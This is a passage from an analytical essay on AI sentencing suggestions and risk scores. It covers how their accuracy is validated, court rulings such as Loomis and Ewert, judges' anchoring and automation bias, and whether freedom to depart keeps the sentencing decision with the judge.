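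Malaysia may soon have a general duty to report AI incidents. Its planned Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill covers AI-related harm and incident reporting, and the National Artificial Intelligence Office opened a public consultation on it on 10 July 2026. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found no provisions on criminal procedure in the published plans. If the definition of an incident includes only breakdowns and obvious failures, the duty would not cover a tool that adds a month to every foreign defendant's sentence.

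## How supervising a suggestion differs from supervising a risk score

An auditor can compare a sentencing suggestion only with other sentences, but can compare a risk score with what people did after their release. Both tools may use the same criminal record, and the judge may receive both results at the same hearing, but the tools serve different purposes and make different kinds of errors.

Suppose a 60-year-old cashier with no record has stolen from her employer for ten years, and a 19-year-old man with four earlier arrests has stolen a bicycle. A sentencing tool would probably suggest the longer term for the cashier, because courts punish large thefts in breach of trust more severely than small ones. A risk tool would probably give the man the higher score, because young people with several arrests are arrested again more often. Both results could be right, but a judge who treated the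 man's score as a reason for a long sentence would be punishing him for something he might do later.

| | Sentencing suggestion | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool estimates | The sentence that past judges or the guidelines would give | How likely the defendant is to reoffend or miss court |
| What could prove it wrong | A legal error, a false input, or past sentences that differ from the suggestion | Across many people, a rate of reoffending that differs from the predicted one |
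| Typical inputs | The offence, the harm, a confession, compensation, previous convictions | Previous arrests, age, work, friends, drug use, attitudes |
| What the judge has to decide | What punishment the law calls for in this case | Whether the law lets risk count in this decision, and how much |

Risk scores and suggested sentences are easy to confuse. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public about automated decisions in four fields. In the prison scenario, a program estimated the risk of reoffending to help decide between a long and a short sentence. The scenario leaves out the question of whether risk should affect the length at all.

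The row on inputs is the least reliable part of the table. Malaysia's sentencing tool uses the offender's age, occupation and marital status, which could just as easily be inputs to a risk score.

### How researchers test a risk score

To validate a risk score, researchers take people who already have one, follow them for a fixed period, and count how many reoffend or miss court. A useless tool can still get a high share of its predictions right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment and judges, points out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a program that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time. The share of correct predictions also depends on the cutoff between low and high risk. A lower cutoff misses fewer people who reoffend but labels more people high-risk who never do, and which error is worse is a question of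 values.

Researchers therefore often use the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on any single cutoff score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 8 and 5, and three who did not had scores of 6, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair someone from the first group with someone from the second. The reoffender has the higher score in every pair except 5 against 6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

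Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of nine tools used in sentencing, with AUCs from 0.42 (worse than guessing) to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Another review, of six pretrial tools including COMPAS, found 0.64 to 0.73. Given one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.57 ranks the reoffender as higher risk 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A tool with an AUC of 0.75 still gets one pair in four wrong.

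A tool can rank people well and still overstate their risk of reoffending. *Calibration* is how closely the predicted percentages match what happens. If 200 people have a predicted risk of 30%, about 60 of them should reoffend. Suppose only 30 do, because the tool's estimates are all twice as high as they should be. The AUC stays the same, since the order hasn't changed, but when a judge reads "30%", the real risk is 15%. A judge deciding about one defendant needs to know this, yet according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi very few validation studies report calibration.

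The later events are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Nobody can observe whether a person in prison would have reoffended outside, so researchers rely on the people whom judges released. If judges released them for reasons missing from the data, such as obvious remorse, their behavior may be a poor guide to how those who stayed in prison would have behaved. Researchers also usually count new arrests or convictions instead of crimes. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two districts, but the police catch half of them in the first and a quarter in the second. The records would show 20 reoffenders in the first district and 10 in the second, so a tool that rated people in the first district twice as risky would look perfectly calibrated. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome because courts record them regardless of how many officers are on patrol.

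Even with perfect records, a tool cannot meet every standard of fairness if groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool labels 60 people in A and 20 in B as high-risk, and 60% of those people reoffend in each group, so the label is equally reliable for both. But it wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in A who don't reoffend (48%) and only 8 of the 80 in B (10%).

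### What accuracy means for a suggestion

A sentencing suggestion has no later event of this sort to check it against. Accuracy figures for sentencing formulas measure only how closely the suggestions match sentences that courts had already imposed.

The case of Zhao Chunhua, who ran a shooting stall, shows why a match with the court's sentence is little evidence that a suggestion is right. A tool that suggested the trial court's 42 months would have scored 100% at first. A month later, the appeal court cut the term to 36 months, and the same suggestion would have scored only 83%, although what she had done with the guns had not changed.

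Researchers also cannot count a suggestion tool's false alarms the way they can count a risk tool's. If a risk tool labels people high-risk and they stay out of trouble after release, the statistics count them as errors. But if a tool suggests 18 months where 12 would have been right, and the judge agrees, the case counts as a success. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment partly because missed court dates and new offences give researchers a fairly clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of an opinion is inherently hard to measure.

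### What the Wisconsin court allowed

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped charges over a drive-by shooting, but the plea agreement let the judge take them into account. The presentence report, which gives the judge background on the defendant, included high COMPAS scores for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still used them to argue about the sentence, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, in ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

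In the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis made three arguments that the risk scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

One of the defendant's objections was that he could not test the accuracy of a COMPAS score when the developer, Northpointe, kept the formula secret. The court answered that he could check what went into it. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. He could correct these, and he could argue that other facts made the score misleading. This check is limited, because a defendant who confirms that he had 12 arrests still doesn't know whether they should produce a score of 7 or 10. Outside research did not settle whether the scores were accurate. A 2007 report for California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among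 the state's prisoners. A 2010 Californian study found that it reached the conventional standard of 0.70 for general reoffending but not for violence.

Loomis also argued that COMPAS describes groups, while he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups. Someone who has never committed a violent offence can score medium or high on the violence scale if they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have failed on supervision before. But the court thought that a judge who weighs the score with other facts still gives an individual sentence, and that judges should use discretion in deciding how far the score fits the defendant.

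Loomis's remaining objection was that COMPAS considers sex. The two sides couldn't agree on how it did so because its method was secret. The State believed that the program compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis argued that it counted being male as a cause of crime. The court accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on sex in sentencing him.

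The court therefore allowed COMPAS, under conditions. A judge may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the terms of probation or supervision. The judge may not use it to determine how severe the sentence is or whether the offender goes to prison, and it can't be the deciding factor on community supervision. The judge has to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

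- Northpointe keeps the way it weighs the factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS may rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed it for prison, probation and parole decisions, not for sentencing.

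The permitted and forbidden uses of a risk score overlap. A judge who concludes, partly from the score, that community supervision would be unsafe has in effect used the score to choose prison. This is close to what happened to Loomis, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence, largely because the trial judge later said that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but no one could check, and people are bad at identifying what influenced their decisions.

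Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) made a similar distinction when Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, which it declined to do. Justice Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet their court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

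### Indiana and Canada

The Indiana Supreme Court had set a similar limit six years earlier, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). Malenchik's sentence was six years, two of them suspended, for receiving stolen property as a habitual offender. The probation department had rated him high-risk on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers criminal history, work, family, friends, leisure and attitudes. The court held that the score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating factor and must not determine the length of the sentence. Judges may use it to decide whether to suspend a sentence and to choose treatment and probation conditions.

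The court reasoned that the score's inputs depend partly on the probation officer's judgment. An officer who fills in the LSI-R has to decide, for example, whether someone's attitudes show "some room for improvement" or a stronger need. The sentencing judge, having heard the evidence, may see the person differently. The score would then bring the officer's opinion into the sentence as a number.

The *Malenchik* rule also applies to low scores. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) summarizes a case decided the same day as *Malenchik*. A defendant convicted of child molesting wanted a relatively low LSI-R score to count as mitigation, but the rule did not allow it.

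The Indiana Supreme Court welcomed software that predicts behaviour but was more suspicious of anything resembling a sentencing suggestion. It repeated its disapproval of any effort "to force a sentence to result from some algorithm" based on the number and type of crimes. The remark doesn't settle whether an Indiana judge could use an advisory suggestion, because that wouldn't force a sentence. The court's wariness of calculating punishment contrasts with Chinese guidelines, which reduce that task to percentages.

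Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, challenged five psychological and statistical tools whose results the prison service had considered when deciding on his security level, parole and temporary absences. The developers had tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders was accurate. The service had known since 2000 of the concern about using the tools on Indigenous prisoners, but had kept using them without researching it. The majority did not find that the tools gave wrong results for these prisoners, and Ewert's expert couldn't say whether the cultural bias he expected was slight or serious. To keep using the tools, the service would at least have to study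 whether they worked differently for Indigenous people.

The service had argued that a statistical score cannot be "accurate" or "inaccurate" and can only predict well or badly. The Supreme Court of Canada replied that, in that case, the duty required the service to rely on scores that predict strongly. Two judges disagreed with the majority about the duty. They read it as requiring the service to record test scores correctly, not to investigate the tests. Ewert's constitutional claims failed.

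*Ewert* concerned a prison service and a particular statute, so it doesn't bind a sentencing court. But it deals with a problem that *Loomis* left to the defendant. Loomis could check 21 answers but had to challenge a secret formula without help. Ewert had to give a good reason to doubt the tools, and the institution that used them had to do the research.

### Which safeguards work for suggestions

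The ban on using a score to set the length of a sentence can't apply to sentencing suggestions, because most of these tools suggest a length. This removes the limit that both American courts stressed most. If judges obey the ban, a mistaken risk score mainly affects where and how someone serves a sentence, while a mistaken suggestion directly concerns the number of months.

The requirement that judges give independent reasons could apply to suggested sentences too, but it would be a weaker check. With a COMPAS score, the judge can point to other factors in the case, but a suggested sentence already takes most of those factors into account. A judge who cites the weight of the drug, the guilty plea and the defendant's record is repeating the tool's inputs, and those facts might support eight months or twelve just as well as the suggested ten. To be independent of the suggestion, the judge's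 reasons would have to explain why the sentence should be that length.

The written warnings that judges get about risk scores would need little change for sentence suggestions. Wisconsin judges have to be told that COMPAS uses a national sample and has not been validated locally, and magistrates in Kuala Lumpur would need a similar warning that their tool uses data from Borneo. Access to the inputs also helps judges supervise both kinds of tool, and it is more useful when a judge can recalculate the result.

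The Wisconsin court's argument for including sex in a risk score should not carry over to tools that suggest sentences. Including sex can bring a risk score's predictions closer to how often men and women reoffend, but it can make a sentencing tool more accurate only by bringing its suggestions closer to how differently judges have treated men and women.

The duty to investigate in *Ewert* raises the same difficulty. Researchers could show that a sentencing tool predicts a minority's sentences as accurately as everyone else's, but this would not reassure a defendant from that minority if courts had been sentencing its members too harshly. The research would have to compare the sentences that minority and other defendants received for similar conduct, as well as comparing the tool's suggestions with actual sentences.

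### Where the two tasks mix

A previous conviction can lengthen a sentence because it makes the offender more blameworthy or because it makes another offence more likely. A tool that learns from past judgments usually can't separate these reasons. Suppose judges added four months for a previous conviction, two for blame and two because they feared another crime. The tool would learn to add four months, two of which rest on past judges' predictions that nobody has validated. In Wisconsin or Indiana, a judge could not add those two months on the basis of a risk score, even a validated one.

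A judge who also sees a risk score may count the conviction again. The Indiana court accepted that LSI-R results overlap with other evidence, because evidence at sentencing often does. The overlap is reasonable when the score affects a different decision, such as whether to suspend the term. But if the judge accepts the four months the suggestion adds for the conviction, then adds two more for a high score, the same conviction has lengthened the sentence twice.

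Some legislatures have written risk assessments into their sentencing rules. According to the Wisconsin court, as of 2016 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment, Pennsylvania had provided for one to help determine sentences, and Oklahoma required one to decide who was eligible for community punishment. A program that applied such rules would use a risk score to suggest a sentence. Suppose the rules recommend 12 months in prison but probation for anyone who scores below 5, so that a single point can decide whether a defendant goes to prison. The judge can check in seconds that the program applied the rule. Whether the score should affect the sentence this much depends on its AUC and calibration for local defendants, and neither measure can justify setting the cutoff at 5. The program should at least show the judge when a one-point difference in the score would have changed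 the suggestion.

In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing risk tool that recommends keeping some offenders out of prison. In a simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, always following its recommendations would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. Researchers can estimate these effects, but a legislature has to decide whether less imprisonment is worth slightly more reoffending. A judge who follows the tool is applying that decision.

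Shanghai's 206 System assesses how dangerous defendants are to society and also recommends sentences. Chinese criminal law includes prevention among the purposes of punishment, so a judge there may have a legal reason to consider danger. But a judge who can't see the algorithms can't tell whether the suggested sentence already accounts for it. Employment history, for example, might affect the danger assessment, the sentence or both. The judge could therefore count danger twice by adding time for it, or leave it out by wrongly assuming the suggestion includes it. The supplier could prevent both mistakes by calculating the sentence without the danger assessment and showing the two results separately.

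### Are suggestions easier to supervise?

There is a plausible argument that a judge can supervise a sentencing suggestion more easily than a risk score:

1. To supervise a tool, a judge has to be able to notice when its result is wrong for the defendant in court.
2. This is easier when the inputs are facts that the court has to establish anyway and that both sides can dispute.
3. A suggestion uses such facts, for example the weight of a drug, a confession or compensation. A risk score often uses others, such as friends, leisure and attitudes.
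4. Turning facts into a sentence is a judge's ordinary work, while turning a life history into a probability is not.
5. A judge can therefore supervise a suggestion more easily.

The second premise is sound, but correct inputs don't guarantee a correct result. Loomis could confirm every answer in his report without learning whether the score was right. Similarly, if the tool's formula is secret, a magistrate can confirm the weight of the drug without learning whether the suggested sentence is right.

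The third premise is convincing if we compare Little Judge Bao, where the user ticks factors from official guidelines, with the LSI-R, which includes ratings of attitudes. It is much less convincing if we compare the Malaysian tool with COMPAS. The Malaysian tool considers a defendant's marital status, which may have no bearing on a drug sentence, while Loomis's 21 COMPAS answers were mostly about his criminal record, which the court had to consider anyway.

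The fourth premise depends on how the tool calculates. A judge can redo guideline arithmetic, but not the work of a deep neural network with more than 50 variables. Some risk scores are also simple enough to add up by hand, such as the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool that has nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers. The familiarity of a suggested sentence is also a danger. Most judges know they are not statisticians and may treat "high risk" with caution, but they have handed down many sentences of ten months, so "ten months" may seem to need less explanation.

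The argument therefore shows that suggestions are easier to supervise than risk scores when the tool uses only proved sentencing factors and prints its calculation, but not that this is true of suggestions in general.

A more basic objection is that no later event can show a suggested sentence to be wrong. Even people who disagree about punishment can eventually see from the records that a risk tool has doubled its estimates of everyone's risk, but no record can show them that a sentencing tool is three months too severe for everyone. On this view, suggestions are harder to supervise because the judge never learns from experience which ones to distrust.

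Risk scores are easier to audit than suggested sentences because researchers can compare the scores with who reoffends. But a judge can't tell from one case whether a score was right. If someone with a predicted risk of 70% never reoffends, the score may still have been right, since about three in ten people with that risk wouldn't reoffend. Only the results for a large group can expose a bad tool, and researchers have those results, while the judge at the hearing doesn't. Suggestions may still be easier for a judge to check in an individual case.

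A second reply is that a suggestion contains claims that can be shown to be false, even if "ten months is right" can't be tested. It may depend on the claim that the guidelines allow a 60% reduction, or that courts gave 8 to 12 months in similar cases. A judge can look up the guidelines and, with access to the cases, check the past sentences. If either claim is false, the suggestion loses its support. An appeal can expose other errors, though the appeal court offers another legal opinion, not an independent measurement.

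Researchers can also test decisions by their results when the law gives those decisions a measurable aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues on bail, in a place where judges could consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. A program trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. Such a program resembles a sentencing tool because it learned what judges do rather than what defendants do, yet the researchers could still compare its results with the judges'. Sentencing, however, has several aims. Researchers could measure whether suggested sentences reduce reoffending, but a tool might achieve that by suggesting far longer terms than people deserve. As the Wisconsin court noted, the risk of future crime has no role in a sentence based purely on blame.

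These replies deal with false inputs, legal mistakes and unrepresentative comparisons, but not with a tool that suggests sentences three months too long because courts have been imposing sentences three months too long. Such a tool can have true inputs, correct arithmetic and a representative comparison, so a judge who rejects its suggestion has to be prepared to say that the usual sentence is wrong.

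## Does freedom to depart keep the decision with the judge?

A judge who thinks the usual sentence is wrong for a defendant is free to impose another. Officials defend sentencing tools by pointing to this freedom. The Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak told Liew that the Malaysian tool's suggestions do not bind judges and have never compromised their discretion. China's top judge has warned courts against relying too heavily on AI and insisted that only judges bear responsibility for judgments, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

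According to the argument that freedom to depart keeps the decision with the judge, the judge forms an independent view of the case and treats the software's suggestion as one more opinion. The judge can notice a bad suggestion and depart from it without being punished. Judges do sometimes depart, which shows that the freedom is real. On this argument, the software only gives advice, so the decision remains with the judge.

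Freedom to depart could keep the decision with the judge in law but not in practice. A judge who took their opinion from the tool, or had no time to check its suggestion, would sign the sentence it suggested even though no rule required it.

### An independent view

The main reason to doubt the judge's independence is anchoring, the influence of a number seen first on a later judgment. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested it on legal professionals in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). In the dice experiment, as Englich describes it in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), junior lawyers with some experience of criminal cases read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The researchers had loaded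 the dice so that everyone got either three or nine months on probation. The lawyers said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence as if they were the judge.

The lawyers given the higher demand imposed sentences averaging 7.81 months, compared with 5.28 months for those given the lower one. A 6-month difference between the demands produced a difference of about 2.5 months between the average sentences. This is a pull of 0.42 on the scale used earlier for the feedback loop, where 0 is no influence and 1 is complete obedience. Yet 79% of the lawyers had described the demand as irrelevant to their decision.

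Experience doesn't seem to protect judges from the influence of a suggested number. Practising judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years in the profession read the same case with a demand that the researchers told them was random, and the higher demand again led to longer sentences. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, report a test on trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. A computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 34 or 12 months. The judges who considered the higher demand gave almost 8 months more, or about 36% of the 22-month gap between the demands. According to Englich, the experienced judges' sentences were just as biased as those of junior lawyers, and the judges differed only in being more certain of them. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, studied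 more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that misleading reference numbers distorted their decisions too.

Defenders of the tools can reply that a suggested sentence, unlike a dice roll, contains information about past cases, so a sensible judge ought to move towards it. That movement is also how the tools are supposed to make sentencing more consistent. Experienced judges who read the shoplifting case gave anything from an acquittal to 15 months in prison. If one judge would give 6 months and another 12, and both see a suggestion of 10 with a pull of 0.4, they end up at 7.6 and 11.2 months, and the gap between them shrinks from 6 months to 3.6. But the tool can make sentences more alike only by changing what judges would otherwise have decided, so a court can't promise both a large gain in consistency and fully independent judges.

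The dice experiment shows that even a number that deserves no weight can pull a sentence towards it. A judge who moves two months towards a suggestion may have considered it carefully, or may have been anchored by it as the lawyers were by the dice, and probably can't tell which. Reminding judges that the suggestion doesn't bind them is unlikely to solve this. In other experiments that Englich reviews, people were no less anchored when they were warned about the effect or had a strong motive to be accurate.

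Selective accessibility, one of the explanations she discusses, may account for this. A lawyer deciding whether nine months is too much thinks about what might justify it, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Those facts are then fresh in the lawyer's mind when choosing a sentence. If this is right, a judge's reasons for a sentence can all be sincere and true but still lean towards the suggestion.

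The lawyers in these experiments read papers and had no defendant in front of them. In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) studied real felony sentences in Cook County, which includes Chicago. After sentencing someone for first-degree murder, judges gave sentences that were 13% longer, so 24 months would become about 27. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge. This is good evidence that irrelevant events influence real sentences, but weaker evidence that numbers on a screen do, because a murder case may affect a judge in ways other than through the length of its sentence.

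Judges might also discount a number because a machine produced it. The closest recent test, *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, used members of the public. About 1,700 people in Japan took part in each of two online experiments. They read murder cases, with or without mitigating circumstances, in which a human judge and an AI made conflicting recommendations, then chose a sentence on an eight-point scale. The mitigating circumstances changed their sentences, but they showed no statistically significant tendency to side with the judge or the AI. That doesn't prove they trusted both equally, which is why *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a reanalysis of the data, separates the size of an effect from its statistical significance. The result is most relevant to Taiwan, where lay citizens help decide sentences in serious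 cases. Professional judges may be more or less suspicious of software than members of the public.

### Noticing a bad suggestion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. A judge with automation bias skips some of the work of deciding a sentence, whereas an anchored judge does that work but ends up too close to the suggested number.

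The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of the error in settings such as aviation. People act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems the system fails to flag. In sentencing, a magistrate might accept ten months simply because the tool suggested it. Less obviously, a judge in a court with deviation warnings may take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the sentence is right, although the software only compared it with past sentences and may have had no field for the most important fact in the case.

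The report also describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. The task resembles checking the sentencing factors that software has found in a case file. Accepting the list takes one click, while noticing that it omits a confession means rereading the file. In the Little Judge Bao example, leaving out one mitigating factor raised the suggestion from 27–28 months to 40–42. Neither range looks absurd, so the judge would have to return to the facts to find the mistake.

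That takes time, and courts often introduce these tools because they have too little of it. Judges in Shenzhen processed 50% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 with the help of an AI system, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. If they worked the same hours, each case got a third less time, for example 40 minutes instead of 60. Unless the software saved 20 minutes of clerical work per case, the judges in this example had less time to read, think and check. The number of completed cases doesn't show whether it did. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reports a similar claim from the Supreme People's Court, that AI has cut judges' workload by more than a third. If a court uses all the saved time for new cases, none is left for supervising the software.

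Judges also need to know what kinds of mistakes to look for. Malaysia doesn't require them to train in AI, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that training for users of court AI in China is neither mandatory nor systematic. Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, thinks young magistrates are especially likely to accept a suggestion without question. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he says in Reuters' *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022). A court had followed the tool in sentencing one of his clients, too harshly in his view, so he is not neutral, but the comparison is plausible. Long experience may not protect a judge from anchoring, but a new magistrate, who has seen few minor drug cases, should find it harder than an experienced judge to recognise that a suggested sentence for one is far too high.

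### What a departure costs

Accounts of the Malaysian tool mention no sanction for a magistrate who departs from its suggestion. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and documents, reports that in China a judge whose draft judgment triggers a deviation warning must justify the difference to the court's leadership before going any further. Some platforms also propose a correction. One provincial high court described this as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

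Suppose the software predicts 20 months, and the court has set it to warn judges when their sentence differs from the prediction by more than 30%. A judge who thinks 13 months is right, which is 35% below the prediction, can write a justification and wait for an answer, or impose 14 months, which is exactly 30% below and triggers no warning. On a busy day, 14 months may seem close enough. The defendant then serves an extra month even though no one has overruled the judge. If many judges did this, an unusual number of sentences would fall just inside the threshold, and a court could easily check its records for that pattern.

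A departure may also arouse suspicion. According to The Decoder, the Supreme People's Court says its system monitors cases for possible wrong decisions or corruption. A very lenient sentence can result from mercy, carelessness or a bribe, and a judge who has to explain one to a superior must rule out the last two. If a higher court later overturns the sentence, the record shows that the judge ignored a warning. Wu and Lin found that the complexity of Shanghai's 206 System makes it easy to pass the blame for a wrong sentence between the prosecutor, the judge, the developer and the algorithm. Official policy makes judges solely responsible whether or not they follow the system's suggestion, but a judge who departs from it has nobody else to blame.

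The warnings still have some justification, because they should catch bribed judges and it is reasonable to ask for an explanation of an unusual sentence. But judges don't have to justify giving an ordinary sentence to an unusual defendant, which can also be a mistake. In Zhao Chunhua's case, a warning system that knew only the number of guns would probably not have flagged the trial court's sentence of three and a half years, but would have flagged the appeal court's decision to let her go home. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Sentencing in Chinese Criminal Justice* (Shi, 2022) lists AI's inability to make value judgements among the concerns about using it for sentencing. Judges make up for that inability by departing from the suggested sentence, so discouraging departures makes the problem more serious.

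Luo doesn't report how many warnings judges receive or how often they change a sentence in response, and his account covers judgments in general as well as criminal sentences. It therefore shows that Chinese judges have a reason to conform, but not how much this lengthens or shortens the average sentence.

Guilty pleas restrict the judge further. According to Wu and Lin, 87% of Chinese criminal cases go through the plea leniency procedure. In these cases, the court must in principle adopt the prosecutor's recommendation. The prosecutor may already have used the software's prediction to persuade the defendant to plead guilty, offering to recommend the lower end of the range. By the time the judge sees the number, the prosecutor has proposed it and the defendant has agreed to it, so a judge who departs from it also upsets their bargain.

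### How often judges depart

Judges do depart from the suggested sentences. On the Malaysian tool's first day in Sabah, one sentence exceeded the suggestion by two months and another matched a suggestion of nine months (Ker, 2020, *Artificial intelligence is helping courts in Sabah decide jail time*). The Khazanah Research Institute later analysed cases from the pilot in Sabah and Sarawak, which covered rape and drug possession. Reuters reports that judges followed the suggestion in a third of these cases. In the rest, some judges reduced the suggested sentence because of mitigating factors, and some increased it because they thought it too weak a deterrent.

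Judges rejected two suggestions out of three, sometimes for a harsher sentence and sometimes for a more lenient one, and for ordinary legal reasons. This appears to be the best evidence for the official defence, but Reuters doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to tell how often judges follow the tool in general. If they followed 3 suggestions out of 9, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. If they followed 100 out of 300, it would be roughly 28% to 39%. It is also unclear whether a sentence had to match the suggestion exactly to count as following it. The courts' AI committee said in 2021 that magistrates used the tool in more than 90% of cases, which is consistent with the lower figure because a magistrate can use the tool and then reject the result.

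Even a precise follow rate would not measure the tool's influence. With a pull of 0.4, a judge who would have given 16 months without the tool imposes 13.6 after seeing a suggestion of 10. The statistics count this as a departure, although the suggestion took more than two months off the sentence. If another judge had already settled on 10 months, the suggestion changed nothing, but the statistics count the judge as following it. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that Malaysian judges do depart from the suggestion but treat it as a reference point, which is what psychologists mean by an anchor. Officials can cite those departures as proof of independence, but the suggestion may still have influenced the sentences.

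The Shanghai figures, by contrast, show more agreement, but not necessarily more obedience. Wu and Lin report that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the help of the 206 System and 65.6% of those made without it, so the rejection rate was about 30% lower with AI support. One possible explanation is that judges defer to the software. Another is that the software makes prosecutors better at predicting what judges want, in which case the judges haven't changed. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors were anchored by the system's number and had great difficulty deviating from it, even when the case warranted it.

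The software may also have had no effect on acceptance. In the summary of their research, Wu and Lin don't explain why some cases were handled with the system and others without it, or how many there were of each. Prosecutors might have used it mostly for simple cases. In the following example with invented acceptance rates, judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, whether or not the prosecutor used AI.

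| | Simple cases (80% accepted) | Difficult cases (50% accepted) | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI support | 86% of cases | 14% of cases | 75.8% |
| Without AI support | 52% of cases | 48% of cases | 65.6% |

The mix of cases alone is enough to produce the whole gap. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare similar cases or, better, randomly choose which cases get AI support. They would also need to know whether the judge had seen the system's prediction. Agreement between the prosecutor and the judge would be much less reassuring if they had used the same software than if they had worked separately.

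Research on risk scores is further along, and it gives some support to the official defence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In one laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, the American pretrial tool, followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence of excessive reliance, and in Virginia the influence of the recommendations declined over time.

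Other results suggest a larger influence. A review of 22 earlier studies found an odds ratio of 0.63 for imprisonment when courts used risk assessments, which would lower an imprisonment rate of 50% to about 39%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this reduction small, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

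These results may not carry over to suggested sentences. A judge has to translate a score of 7 out of 10 into a decision, and may decide that it hardly matters. A suggestion of ten months is already in the units of the sentence, like the demands in the anchoring experiments. I expect this to make suggestions more influential than scores, but only a trial with real sentencing judges could confirm it.

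Research on scores also shows that departing from a tool's recommendation doesn't always improve the decision. In Virginia, judges were more likely to depart towards leniency for defendants of some ages, family situations and kinds of employment, and more likely to give Black defendants longer sentences than the tool recommended. In a study of 62 judges making release decisions, some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Others did worse, partly because they jailed defendants with out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict how those defendants would behave. Researchers could tell which judges did better because they knew what happened after release. For suggested sentences, a court can only examine the reasons for the departures and check whether the departures favour one group over another.

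### Changing the order of work and the display

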